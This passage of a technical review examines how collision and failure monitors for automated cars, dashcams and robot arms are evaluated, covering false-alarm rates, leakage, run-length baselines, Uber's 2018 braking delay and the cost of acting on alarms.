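| | Always "no injury" | Artificial crashes, unscreened | Artificial crashes, best screening |
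|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 86.9% | 87.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 33.3% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.317 | 0.358 | 0.378 |
| Recall, no injury | 100% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Recall, minor injury | 0% | 12.1% | 17.6% |
| Recall, moderate or worse | 0% | about 0% | 0% |

Screening raised the average number of minor-injury crashes the model identified from 4 to 5.8, out of about 33 in each test set. The model also wrongly predicted injuries in about 19 crashes where nobody was hurt. It identified none of the roughly ten crashes that were more serious, and the published averages imply that it found none without screening either.

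Even the small gain for minor injuries may be overstated, because Li and colleagues tried 16 combinations of the four scores, including no screening, and the best result in the table is from the combination that did best on the test data. Still, all 15 combinations with screening had higher balanced accuracy than the one without, which suggests that screening helps a little. The combination with the highest accuracy, 87.6%, ranked only 14th on balanced accuracy.

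Screening probably can't do much for the most serious class because the committee and the generator are trained on the same 22 crashes. The committee can reject an artificial crash that looks nothing like them, but it has no other information about what a serious crash looks like.

The model seems to have learned something about serious injuries. Its average predicted probability of one is about 1% where the speed limit is 35 mph or lower and 2.7% where it is 50 mph or higher. But the model outputs whichever of the three classes is most probable, and a class that averages 2.7% will almost never be the most probable. A lower threshold for serious injuries would flag some crashes, but the published scores don't show whether those crashes would be the ones that caused serious injuries.

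These data include only crashes, so they can't be used to estimate how often driving becomes unsafe. The 2.2% is the share of crashes that caused more serious injuries, not the risk per mile. The model also couldn't serve as a warning system, because its inputs include what the car collided with. In 54% of the crashes, the automated car was stopped or parked.

### How rare a crash is on the road

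Waymo's crash rate, given earlier, is an estimate of the risk in ordinary driving. It is based on about 180 injury crashes, enough to determine the rate to within about 15%.

At an assumed average of 20 mph, a car covers 0.028 miles in five seconds, so 0.67 injury crashes per million miles amount to one crash in about 54 million five-second windows. At 40 mph, the rate would be one in 27 million.

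Suppose an operator will accept nine false alarms for every correct one. Setting precision to 10% in the earlier formula and solving for the false-alarm rate *F* gives, for a very small prevalence *π* and a recall of *R*,

*F* ≈ 9*πR*.

At 90% recall, the monitor can wrongly flag only one safe window in 6.6 million, or one false alarm in about 9,200 hours (184,000 miles) of driving. The window length doesn't affect this hourly limit, because shorter windows make each crash a smaller share of the total but add proportionally more windows per hour.

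A monitor that also warned of minor collisions and near misses would have a larger allowance, as the next table shows. The serious-injury rate of 0.01 per million miles is Waymo's figure, and the rates in the last two rows are assumptions.

| Event to predict | Driving per event | Five-second windows per event | Driving per permitted false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious-injury crash | 5 million hours | 3.6 billion | 620,000 hours |
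| Any injury crash | 75,000 hours | 54 million | 9,200 hours |
| Events 100 times as common | 750 hours | 540,000 | 92 hours |
| Events 1,000 times as common | 75 hours | 54,000 | 9 hours |

Human drivers crash more often than Waymo's cars, so a monitor for ordinary cars could be allowed somewhat more false alarms. The number allowed depends far more on which events count as dangerous. If the monitor should warn of anything that happens once every 75 hours, it can raise a false alarm about every eight hours and one in ten of its alarms will still be correct.

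### Collision prediction from dashcams

Dashcams record real crashes in large numbers. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes 1,500 clips released by the dashcam company Nexar, of which 400 show collisions, 350 show near-collisions and 750 show normal driving. Nexar's cameras save a video when they detect hard braking or sudden acceleration, and annotators sorted hundreds of thousands of these videos into the three categories.

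The separate test set has 1,344 clips of about ten seconds, half of them positive. A positive clip stops 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds before the event, and the model has to estimate how likely a collision is. The clips come from 568 videos, each supplying up to three, so the test contains far fewer independent events than clips.

In a test where half the clips are positive, dangerous events are about 27,000 times more common than in the most lenient row of the table above, and 27 million times more common than injury crashes alone. As explained earlier, such enrichment inflates precision and AUPRC.

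In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) tested an open-source collision-warning program on four dashcam datasets. The program detects nearby objects and warns when one comes within a set distance. Average precision is the usual way to calculate AUPRC.

| Dataset | Share of clips with a relevant crash | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 4% | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Nexar | 50% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
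| DADA-2000 | 66% | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| DoTA | 89% | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The program ranks clips equally well on DAD and DoTA, with an AUROC of 0.69 on each, but its average precision is 0.11 on DAD and 0.94 on DoTA. The 0.94 looks excellent but is a poor result, because random scores would get about 0.89 on DoTA.

The older datasets also mix accidents that involve the car carrying the camera with accidents that involve only other road users. Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed the accidents in DAD and found that 92% didn't involve the camera car. The figures for DoTA and DADA-2000 were 44% and 41%. A monitor trained on these labels would learn to sound the alarm for a crash two lanes away. DoTA and DADA-2000 also originally had no normal clips, which made it impossible to measure false alarms, so Goldshmidt and colleagues made some from the early, uneventful parts of the crash videos.

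Their own model, BADAS, learned from dashcam clips in which the recording car was in danger. In one experiment its average precision was 0.931, and at its threshold it had a recall of 93.9% and a precision of 78.5%. If half of the test clips were positive, as in the Nexar test set, its false-alarm rate was 26%.

Later versions of BADAS raise fewer false alarms. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) ran the first commercial version over millions of unlabelled drives and sent the clips it scored as dangerous to annotators. They kept the confident false alarms as training examples of safe driving. The false-alarm rate on the Nexar test fell from 10.9% to 4.6%, and they report no loss of recall. Mean average precision across the three warning times rose only from 0.925 to 0.940, so an engineer who looked only at that metric could easily have missed that false alarms had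 fallen by more than half.

A false-alarm rate of 4.6% is still far too high for continuous use. If it applied to every five-second window, the monitor would raise about 33 false alarms an hour. With a recall of 90%, its precision would be 95% on the balanced test, but if dangerous events came every 75 hours, only about one alarm in 2,700 would be correct. If only injury crashes counted, it would be one in 2.7 million. For one alarm in ten to be correct with a dangerous event every 75 hours, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 300 times lower.

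The true rate on the road could be much better than this, because Nexar's normal clips are not typical driving. The car brakes or accelerates sharply in each of them, and steady cruising should cause fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms further but also lower recall. Annotators checked the clips flagged in the search through millions of drives, and the share they confirmed as dangerous is the model's precision in something close to actual use, but Goldshmidt and colleagues don't report it.

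The newest version, which Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini (2026) present in *BADAS-3.0*, scores 0.949 when it judges one window per clip, but 0.892 when it judges a sliding series of windows, as it would have to on the road. In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) trained an ordinary video network on the Nexar data, and it scored much lower, at 0.748.

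Zhou mainly wanted to make the network small and fast enough for a mobile machine. Merging similar information from neighbouring frames made it 1.76 times as fast and lowered the score only slightly, to 0.744. Removing parts of the network was riskier, because this changed the calibration of the network's scores before it made their ranking much worse. If a team sets a threshold on the full network and then installs a trimmed one, the miss rate could therefore change even when AUROC and average precision barely do.

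### Counting false alarms by the hour

Studies of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems come closer to measuring what an operator would experience. *BATON* (2026) uses recordings of ordinary driving to test how well models predict, up to 3 seconds ahead, when control will pass between the driver and the system. Its thresholds allow a fixed number of false alarms per hour of driving. At one false alarm an hour, the best models caught 7%, 28% and 2% of events in the benchmark's three tests. At two an hour, the figures were 12%, 32% and 2%.

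These events are far more common than crashes, and many are probably routine, such as a driver taking over before a junction. The data may also contain few signs that a driver is about to take over. The low recall therefore doesn't show how well a model would predict collisions, but it does show how far recall can fall under a strict limit on false alarms. The limit here is still thousands of times looser than the one for injury crashes.

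A false-alarm rate also depends on the unit being counted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) divides each window of driving into shorter intervals and predicts when the driver will disengage the assistance system. At one setting, the model wrongly flagged 5.3% of safe intervals but 10.0% of safe windows, because a window contains several intervals and a false alarm in any of them counts against the whole window. At the same setting, the model caught 176 of 308 disengagements.

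At a stricter setting, with false alarms in 2.3% of safe windows, the model caught 102 disengagements, or 33%, but only 61 of them at least a second in advance. According to the study, neither percentage is a rate per hour of driving. The 1,268 safe windows are a sample, so the test can't show how often the alarm would sound on a normal journey.

### Braking when there is no danger

Errors matter more when an alarm makes the car brake by itself. BADAS-3.0 also plans a path for the car, and Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini tested these paths on 100 real collisions and near misses from the Nexar videos. A computer checked whether each path would have avoided the other vehicles. For 89 of the incidents, they also cut a matching clip from the same video that ended before the hazard was visible, and counted hard braking or a large swerve in that clip as a false alarm.

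A car that always braked hard would have avoided 98 of the 100 incidents but failed 93% of the matching clips. BADAS-3.0 passed both halves of the test in 39% of pairs, compared with 45% for the actual drivers. It reacted needlessly in 12 of the 89 safe clips (13.5%). Seven of these reactions came from errors in its estimate of the car's own speed, which it had to work out from the video.

The model plans six possible paths and picks one. At first it picked the path a human driver would most likely have taken, and passed only 20% of pairs. Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini then trained the part that picks the path to prefer those without a collision. This nearly doubled the pass rate and left the number of false alarms unchanged.

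### The delay in Uber's test car

Uber's engineers dealt with false alarms by making the company's automated test cars wait before reacting to a possible emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the car handled emergencies.

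The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. It then held back any planned braking for one second. During this "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced the delay because the system might detect dangers that didn't exist and make extreme manoeuvres.

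If the danger was still there after a second, the car braked automatically only if braking within its limits could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and slowed gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to make the impact less severe.

The table combines the report's timeline with the NTSB's final account of the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
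| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Classification changes to an unknown object that isn't moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object several times |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to a bicycle that isn't moving |
| 2.5 | The software predicts that the bicycle will stay in the next lane |
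| 1.5 | Classification changes to an unknown object partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

A collision was judged imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, so a one-second delay left 0.2 seconds. At 44 mph, a car travels about 20 metres in one second.

The delay was only one of the reasons the car failed to stop. The sensors detected the woman more than four seconds before the software recognised the danger. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. One limit restricted how quickly braking could build up, and reaching full force would have taken 1.4 seconds. Immediate braking could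 have reduced the impact speed, but the design ruled out emergency braking for that purpose alone.

The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software would not. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake automatically even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

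Like the rule in the simulated driving tests that required several flagged frames in a row, the one-second wait delayed the car's response to real dangers as well as false alarms. One crash can't show how many needless emergency stops the delay had prevented. But the software detected the hazard 1.2 seconds before impact, so a test that checked only for detection before impact would have recorded a success.

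## Audits of robot failure monitors

Even with a better metric than accuracy, evaluators still have to decide what counts as detecting a failure and whether the detection was useful. In 2026, researchers who re-ran a published robot monitor found that a timer with no sensors could match or beat its balanced accuracy on most tasks. Another group found that acting on a monitor's alarms often led to worse results than ignoring them.

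### Counting windows or events

Suppose a test contains ten failures. One fills 91 windows and the other nine fill one window each. A monitor that flags every window of the long failure and misses the other nine failures has a recall of 91% by window and 10% by event. Operators usually care about events, but counting detected events requires a rule for how much of an event the monitor must flag.

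The most lenient rule accepts an alarm anywhere in the event. A scoring method called point adjustment goes further and counts every window of an event as caught if the monitor flags one of them. If 10,000 windows include ten failures of 100 windows each, a program that flags 3% of windows at random will hit about 95% of the failures at least once. Point adjustment raises its F1 from about 0.05 to 0.86. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) reports that point adjustment was the default for years in research on time-series anomalies, and that a 2022 study showed it could give random scores a nearly perfect F1.

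Counting false alarms by event causes a different problem, because a continuous alarm may then count as one false alarm however long it lasts. A monitor that sounds throughout the test would catch every failure with only one false alarm. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) therefore uses the harmonic mean of precision by window and recall by event. In the example, the random program and a constant alarm both score about 0.18 on this measure.

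Lyu tested newer measures like this one by scoring random detectors on six benchmarks. In a single run, random detectors did not easily score well on any of the measures. But when Lyu kept only the best of about ten random attempts, scores on measures based on the ROC curve came close to the best real detector's on a quarter of the recordings. Scores on measures based on precision and recall hardly rose, except on one benchmark.

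Other rules restrict which alarms can count. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), on attacks against industrial control systems, matches each alarm to at most one attack, so one long alarm can't count as detecting several. *InletScope* (2026), on sudden airflow failures in engine inlets, counts a warning only if the alarm starts in the half-second before the failure. An alarm that was already on before then is still on during the failure but gives the pilot no new information.

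The choice of metric can change which monitor looks better. *AeroTSBoost* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored monitors by both AUPRC and event F1 on logs of real drone flights. In one test, the paper's model had a higher AUPRC than a version with fewer features (0.607 against 0.578) but a lower event F1 (0.477 against 0.490). The difference in event F1 is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is safer to call the two models equal on events.

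### Nearly identical windows in training and testing

Monitors often use overlapping windows of readings. If each window has 25 readings and starts one reading after the last, neighbouring windows share 24 readings. If researchers then assign 70% of the windows to training at random, 91% of the test windows will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. This error, known as leakage, can let a classifier score well by repeating the neighbour's label.

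In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) found that carelessly splitting recordings from engines, bearings and a hydraulic rig between training and testing inflated accuracy from 20–60% to 99.9%. They prevent this by dividing each recording into separate chunks, assigning whole chunks to training or testing, and only then cutting the chunks into windows.

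*Propeller Damage Detection* (2026) does the same with 10-second sections of drone flights, but tests on a completely separate flight. This guards against the subtler problem that two sections of one recording still share the same machine and background conditions. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), on identifying drones by their radio signals, points out that a classifier can succeed by recognising the recording instead of the drone.

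The drone logs that Wei and colleagues used show how much a score can depend on how the data are split into training and test sets. Their windows last 9.6 seconds and start every 0.8 seconds, so neighbouring windows share 92% of their readings. When they trained on the earlier part of each flight and tested on the later part, AUPRC was 0.752. It fell to 0.607 when they discarded windows near the boundary between the two parts, and to 0.639 when they tested on flights the model had never seen. Leakage may explain only part of the fall, because discarding windows also cut the number of unsafe test windows from 3,602 to 1,248, and AUPRC changes with prevalence.

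*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) trains a single model for its tests on bearings and changes only the test set, so a lower score can't be due to less varied training data.

### Detection time and time-weighted accuracy

An event count also doesn't measure how late the alarm came. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) limits the allowed delay, while researchers who monitor robot arms usually give more credit for earlier alarms. These researchers score whole runs, and any alarm during a run flags that run as a failure.

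FIPER, the monitor from Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also highly uncertain. Its detection time is the step of the first alarm divided by the time limit, so 0 is the start of the run and 1 is the limit. Time-weighted accuracy, or TWA, is balanced accuracy with a discount for late alarms:

TWA = ½ × [mean credit for failed runs + share of successful runs with no alarm].

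A detected failure scores 1 minus its detection time, and a missed one scores zero. Suppose a monitor detects eight of ten failures, each at a detection time of 0.3, and raises no alarm on seven of ten successful runs. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75 and its TWA is ½ × (0.56 + 0.70) = 0.63. A monitor that flags every run at the first step and one that never raises an alarm both have a TWA of 0.5.

Across five tasks, FIPER had an average balanced accuracy of 0.78, a detection time of 0.30 and a TWA of 0.65. It caught about 92% of failures but raised an alarm in about 35% of successful runs.

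*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses similar metrics for a monitor that scores both the current camera image and the predicted result of the robot's next actions. But its detection time isn't comparable with FIPER's, because FIPER averages over detected failures only, whereas *ReAP* also includes missed failures and gives each a detection time of 1. The monitor in the example has a detection time of 0.30 by FIPER's definition and 0.44 by *ReAP*'s.

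In four simulated settings, ReAP averaged 0.80 for balanced accuracy and 0.71 for TWA. The published averages imply that it caught about 78% of failures and raised false alarms in about 18% of successful runs. ReAP had the highest TWA in all four settings, but FIPER had higher balanced accuracy in one of them, 0.81 against 0.77. FIPER's detection time in that setting was 0.81, compared with 0.33 for ReAP, so a team that chose by balanced accuracy would have picked the monitor that raised alarms much later. On three real-robot tasks, ReAP's averages were almost the same as in simulation, though another monitor had a higher TWA at folding cloth.

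ReAP trains on labels that rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed run and stay at 0 throughout a successful one, so the labels partly measure elapsed time.

### A clock that reads no sensor

Many robot tests end a successful run as soon as the task is done and let a failed run continue to the time limit. The length of a run then reveals its outcome. Römer and colleagues tested monitors that add up their scores over a run and found that they detected failures mainly because failed runs lasted longer.

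Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, worked out how much of a score the length of the runs could explain. They used a clock as a monitor. It raises an alarm at a fixed step, *τ*, in every run that is still going. Let *F*_S(*τ*) be the share of successful runs that have ended by then, and *F*_F(*τ*) the share of failed runs that have ended. The clock catches a share 1 − *F*_F(*τ*) of the failures and leaves a share *F*_S(*τ*) of the successes alone. Its highest possible balanced accuracy is therefore

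ceiling = ½(1 + *D*⁺),

where *D*⁺ is the largest value of *F*_S(*τ*) − *F*_F(*τ*) at any step. Here is an invented example with a limit of 40 steps, in which some failed runs end early.

| Alarm at step | Successes already over | Failures already over | Difference | Clock's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 35 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

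If no other step gives a larger difference, *D*⁺ is 0.7 and the ceiling is 0.85. Anyone can calculate the ceiling from the lengths of the runs before testing a monitor. Li and colleagues did so for 25 published sets of robot runs and found a ceiling of at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful runs also continued to the limit.

They then re-ran FIPER on its original five tasks. They set the clock's thresholds the same way as FIPER's, using successful runs reserved for the purpose.

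| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Clock ceiling | TWA, FIPER | TWA, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.76 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.99 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 1.00 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
| Folding a rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.90 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

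The gap between FIPER and the clock is largest on PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. All 198 failed runs lasted the full 38 steps, while almost all of the 102 successful runs ended sooner. FIPER and the clock both caught at least 98% of the failures, but FIPER raised false alarms in 56% of successful runs and the clock in 6%. FIPER's balanced accuracy of 0.712 on this task is therefore no evidence that its cameras contribute anything. The result doesn't show that FIPER only tracks elapsed time, since most of the clock's advantage comes from fewer false alarms.

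TWA mostly kept the clock from outscoring FIPER, because the clock's alarms come late. The clock's TWA was never significantly higher than FIPER's, and it was clearly lower at stacking and rope folding. But a clock set to the best possible step would have had a TWA of 0.646 at stacking and 0.570 on PushT, slightly above FIPER on both. The clock in the table did badly at stacking only because the thresholds from the successful runs were so high that it never raised an alarm.

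Li and colleagues confirmed in a controlled experiment that the stopping rule was responsible. They ran GR00T N1.7, a robot controller from Nvidia, 816 times in simulation and scored the same runs under two stopping rules. When every run continued to the full time limit, the clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500. When successful runs ended at the moment of success, it was 0.965. They acknowledge that this result is close to inevitable, since every failure lasts to the limit and the clock's threshold comes from the lengths of successful runs.

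Elapsed time is still legitimate evidence. A robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably failing, and a simple timer can detect that. A more elaborate monitor should therefore be judged by how much it adds to a timer. One way to measure this is to compare only the runs still going at a given step, since they have all taken the same time and a timer can't tell them apart. A quarter of the way to the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy on these runs was 0.55 at sorting, 0.60 at stacking, 0.53 on PushT and 0.67 at rope folding. These figures may understate FIPER's ability, because in some runs the robot won't yet have made the mistake that leads to failure.

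In a further test on 1,248 simulated runs, Li and colleagues took a monitor that used the elapsed time and the robot's own movements, and added a measure of how unfamiliar the camera image looked. AUROC rose by 0.0035, far less than the 0.02 they had decided beforehand would be useful. They tested only one simple visual measure on two tasks, so better uses of the camera could add more.

### Whether anyone should act on the alarm

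An early and correct alarm is still useless if nothing can save the run. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulation, where a run can restart from any saved state. Two robot controllers made 1,562 attempts at tabletop tasks and failed 262 times. The researchers saved the state every 8 or 10 steps and restarted from these states 128,340 times. In some restarts, the controller carried on. In others, the robot first followed a fixed recovery script, in which it paused, released any object it was holding and moved back.

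A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. In the main test of one controller, OpenVLA-OFT, 14 of 66 failures contained a recoverable state if the controller carried on, and 34 did if the recovery script was also an option. The last recoverable state in these 34 runs came at a median of step 64 of 220. A simple monitor that warns when the gripper has stopped making progress caught 88% of the failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average.

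The script wasn't always better than letting the controller continue. When the researchers weakened the controller by adding noise to its movements, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable if it continued and 41 if it used the script. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the response as well as the monitor.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether stopping saves money. In their model, an alarm ends the run, someone resets the scene and the robot tries again. A reset costs 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful run costs 0.1. Stopping at alarms is worthwhile if the false-alarm rate, here the share of successful runs that the monitor interrupts, is below

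*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × *c* × (*T*_f − *t*_d) / (Δ + *C*_never), with Δ = 1 + *c* × (*t*_fa − *T*_s).

The terms are:

- *p*, the share of runs that fail, and *d*, the share of failures the monitor flags
- *c*, the cost of one time step
- *T*_f, the step at which a failed run would end, and *t*_d, the average step at which the monitor stops it
- *t*_fa, the average step of a false alarm, and *T*_s, the step at which the interrupted run would have succeeded
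- *C*_never, the average cost of completing a task, including retries, if nobody acts on alarms.

The formula applies the reasoning behind the cost-based threshold to whole runs. For the gripper monitor, stopping a failure saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 units of cost. A false alarm adds about 1.24 units, because someone has to reset the scene and the robot has to start again. With 13.7% of runs failing, the break-even false-alarm rate is 1.0%. The actual rate was 7.25%, so acting on the alarms raised the cost of each completed task by 0.08 units.

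Even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate was only 2.0–3.3%, depending on the controller and on when the false alarms occurred.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made 15 comparisons of real monitors on different test sets and applied five common measures of detection or timing to each. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 cases, yet none of the 15 comparisons showed a lower cost than never intervening. Some of the detection scores were also unreliable because run length alone could identify failures. Every failed run lasted 220 steps, so the number of steps gave an AUROC of 1.000. When the researchers scored only the early part of each run, the gripper monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

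They also tried choosing each monitor's threshold to minimize cost. In five of eight cases, the monitor never raised an alarm on the test data at the lowest-cost threshold, because the cost model assigns a low cost to failures and a high cost to interruptions.

### Rarer failures and physical harm

The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) shrinks as failures become rarer, so the acceptable false-alarm rate falls. The table shows the formula's results at several failure rates, with the other inputs for OpenVLA-OFT held fixed except *C*_never, which falls with the failure rate.

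| Share of runs that fail | Break-even rate, ideal detector | Break-even rate, gripper monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| 13.7% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.075% |
| 0.1% | 0.022% | 0.0075% |

If one run in 1,000 failed, even the ideal detector would have to limit false alarms to one in about 4,600 successful runs. The experiments also showed that monitors help more when failures are common. With the weakened controller, one type of monitor reduced costs in three of six tests, with the largest reduction where 34% of runs failed.

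The cost model leaves out damage. Every failure in the study was a run that reached the time limit, so an alarm could save time but couldn't prevent a broken part or an injury. Suppose each failure also causes harm equivalent to *h* resets, and stopping the robot prevents that harm in a share *s* of the failures the monitor flags. The saving per flagged failure then rises by *sh*. *C*_never also rises, because every new attempt may end in harm.

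This can easily reverse the conclusion. If stopping always prevents the harm, the gripper monitor becomes worthwhile once the harm is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a reset. If only one run in 1,000 fails, the harm has to be about 94 times as bad as a reset. Damage to the robot could be that bad, and injury to a person certainly would be.

More serious harm doesn't make a monitor more useful if its alarms come too late to prevent that harm. As *h* grows, the break-even rate approaches *d* × *s*, the share of all failures in which the alarm prevents harm. The gripper monitor's false-alarm rate of 7.25% is justified only if stopping prevents harm in more than about 8% of the failures the monitor flags, however serious the harm is. The study recorded no harm, so it can't show whether stopping would prevent enough of it. Stopping may also be dangerous if the robot is holding something heavy.

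How far these results apply to drones and cars is uncertain. Li et al. and Ahmedt-Aristizabal et al. studied robots that handle objects, mostly in simulation, and in most of their tests more than a tenth of runs failed. Run length could also have the opposite effect on the road, because a crash ends a drive early, while a long safe drive gives a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Predicting failure from elapsed time alone would then work badly. False alarms would also have different consequences, since a robot arm can usually stop and start again, but a car that stops needlessly in traffic may cause a crash.
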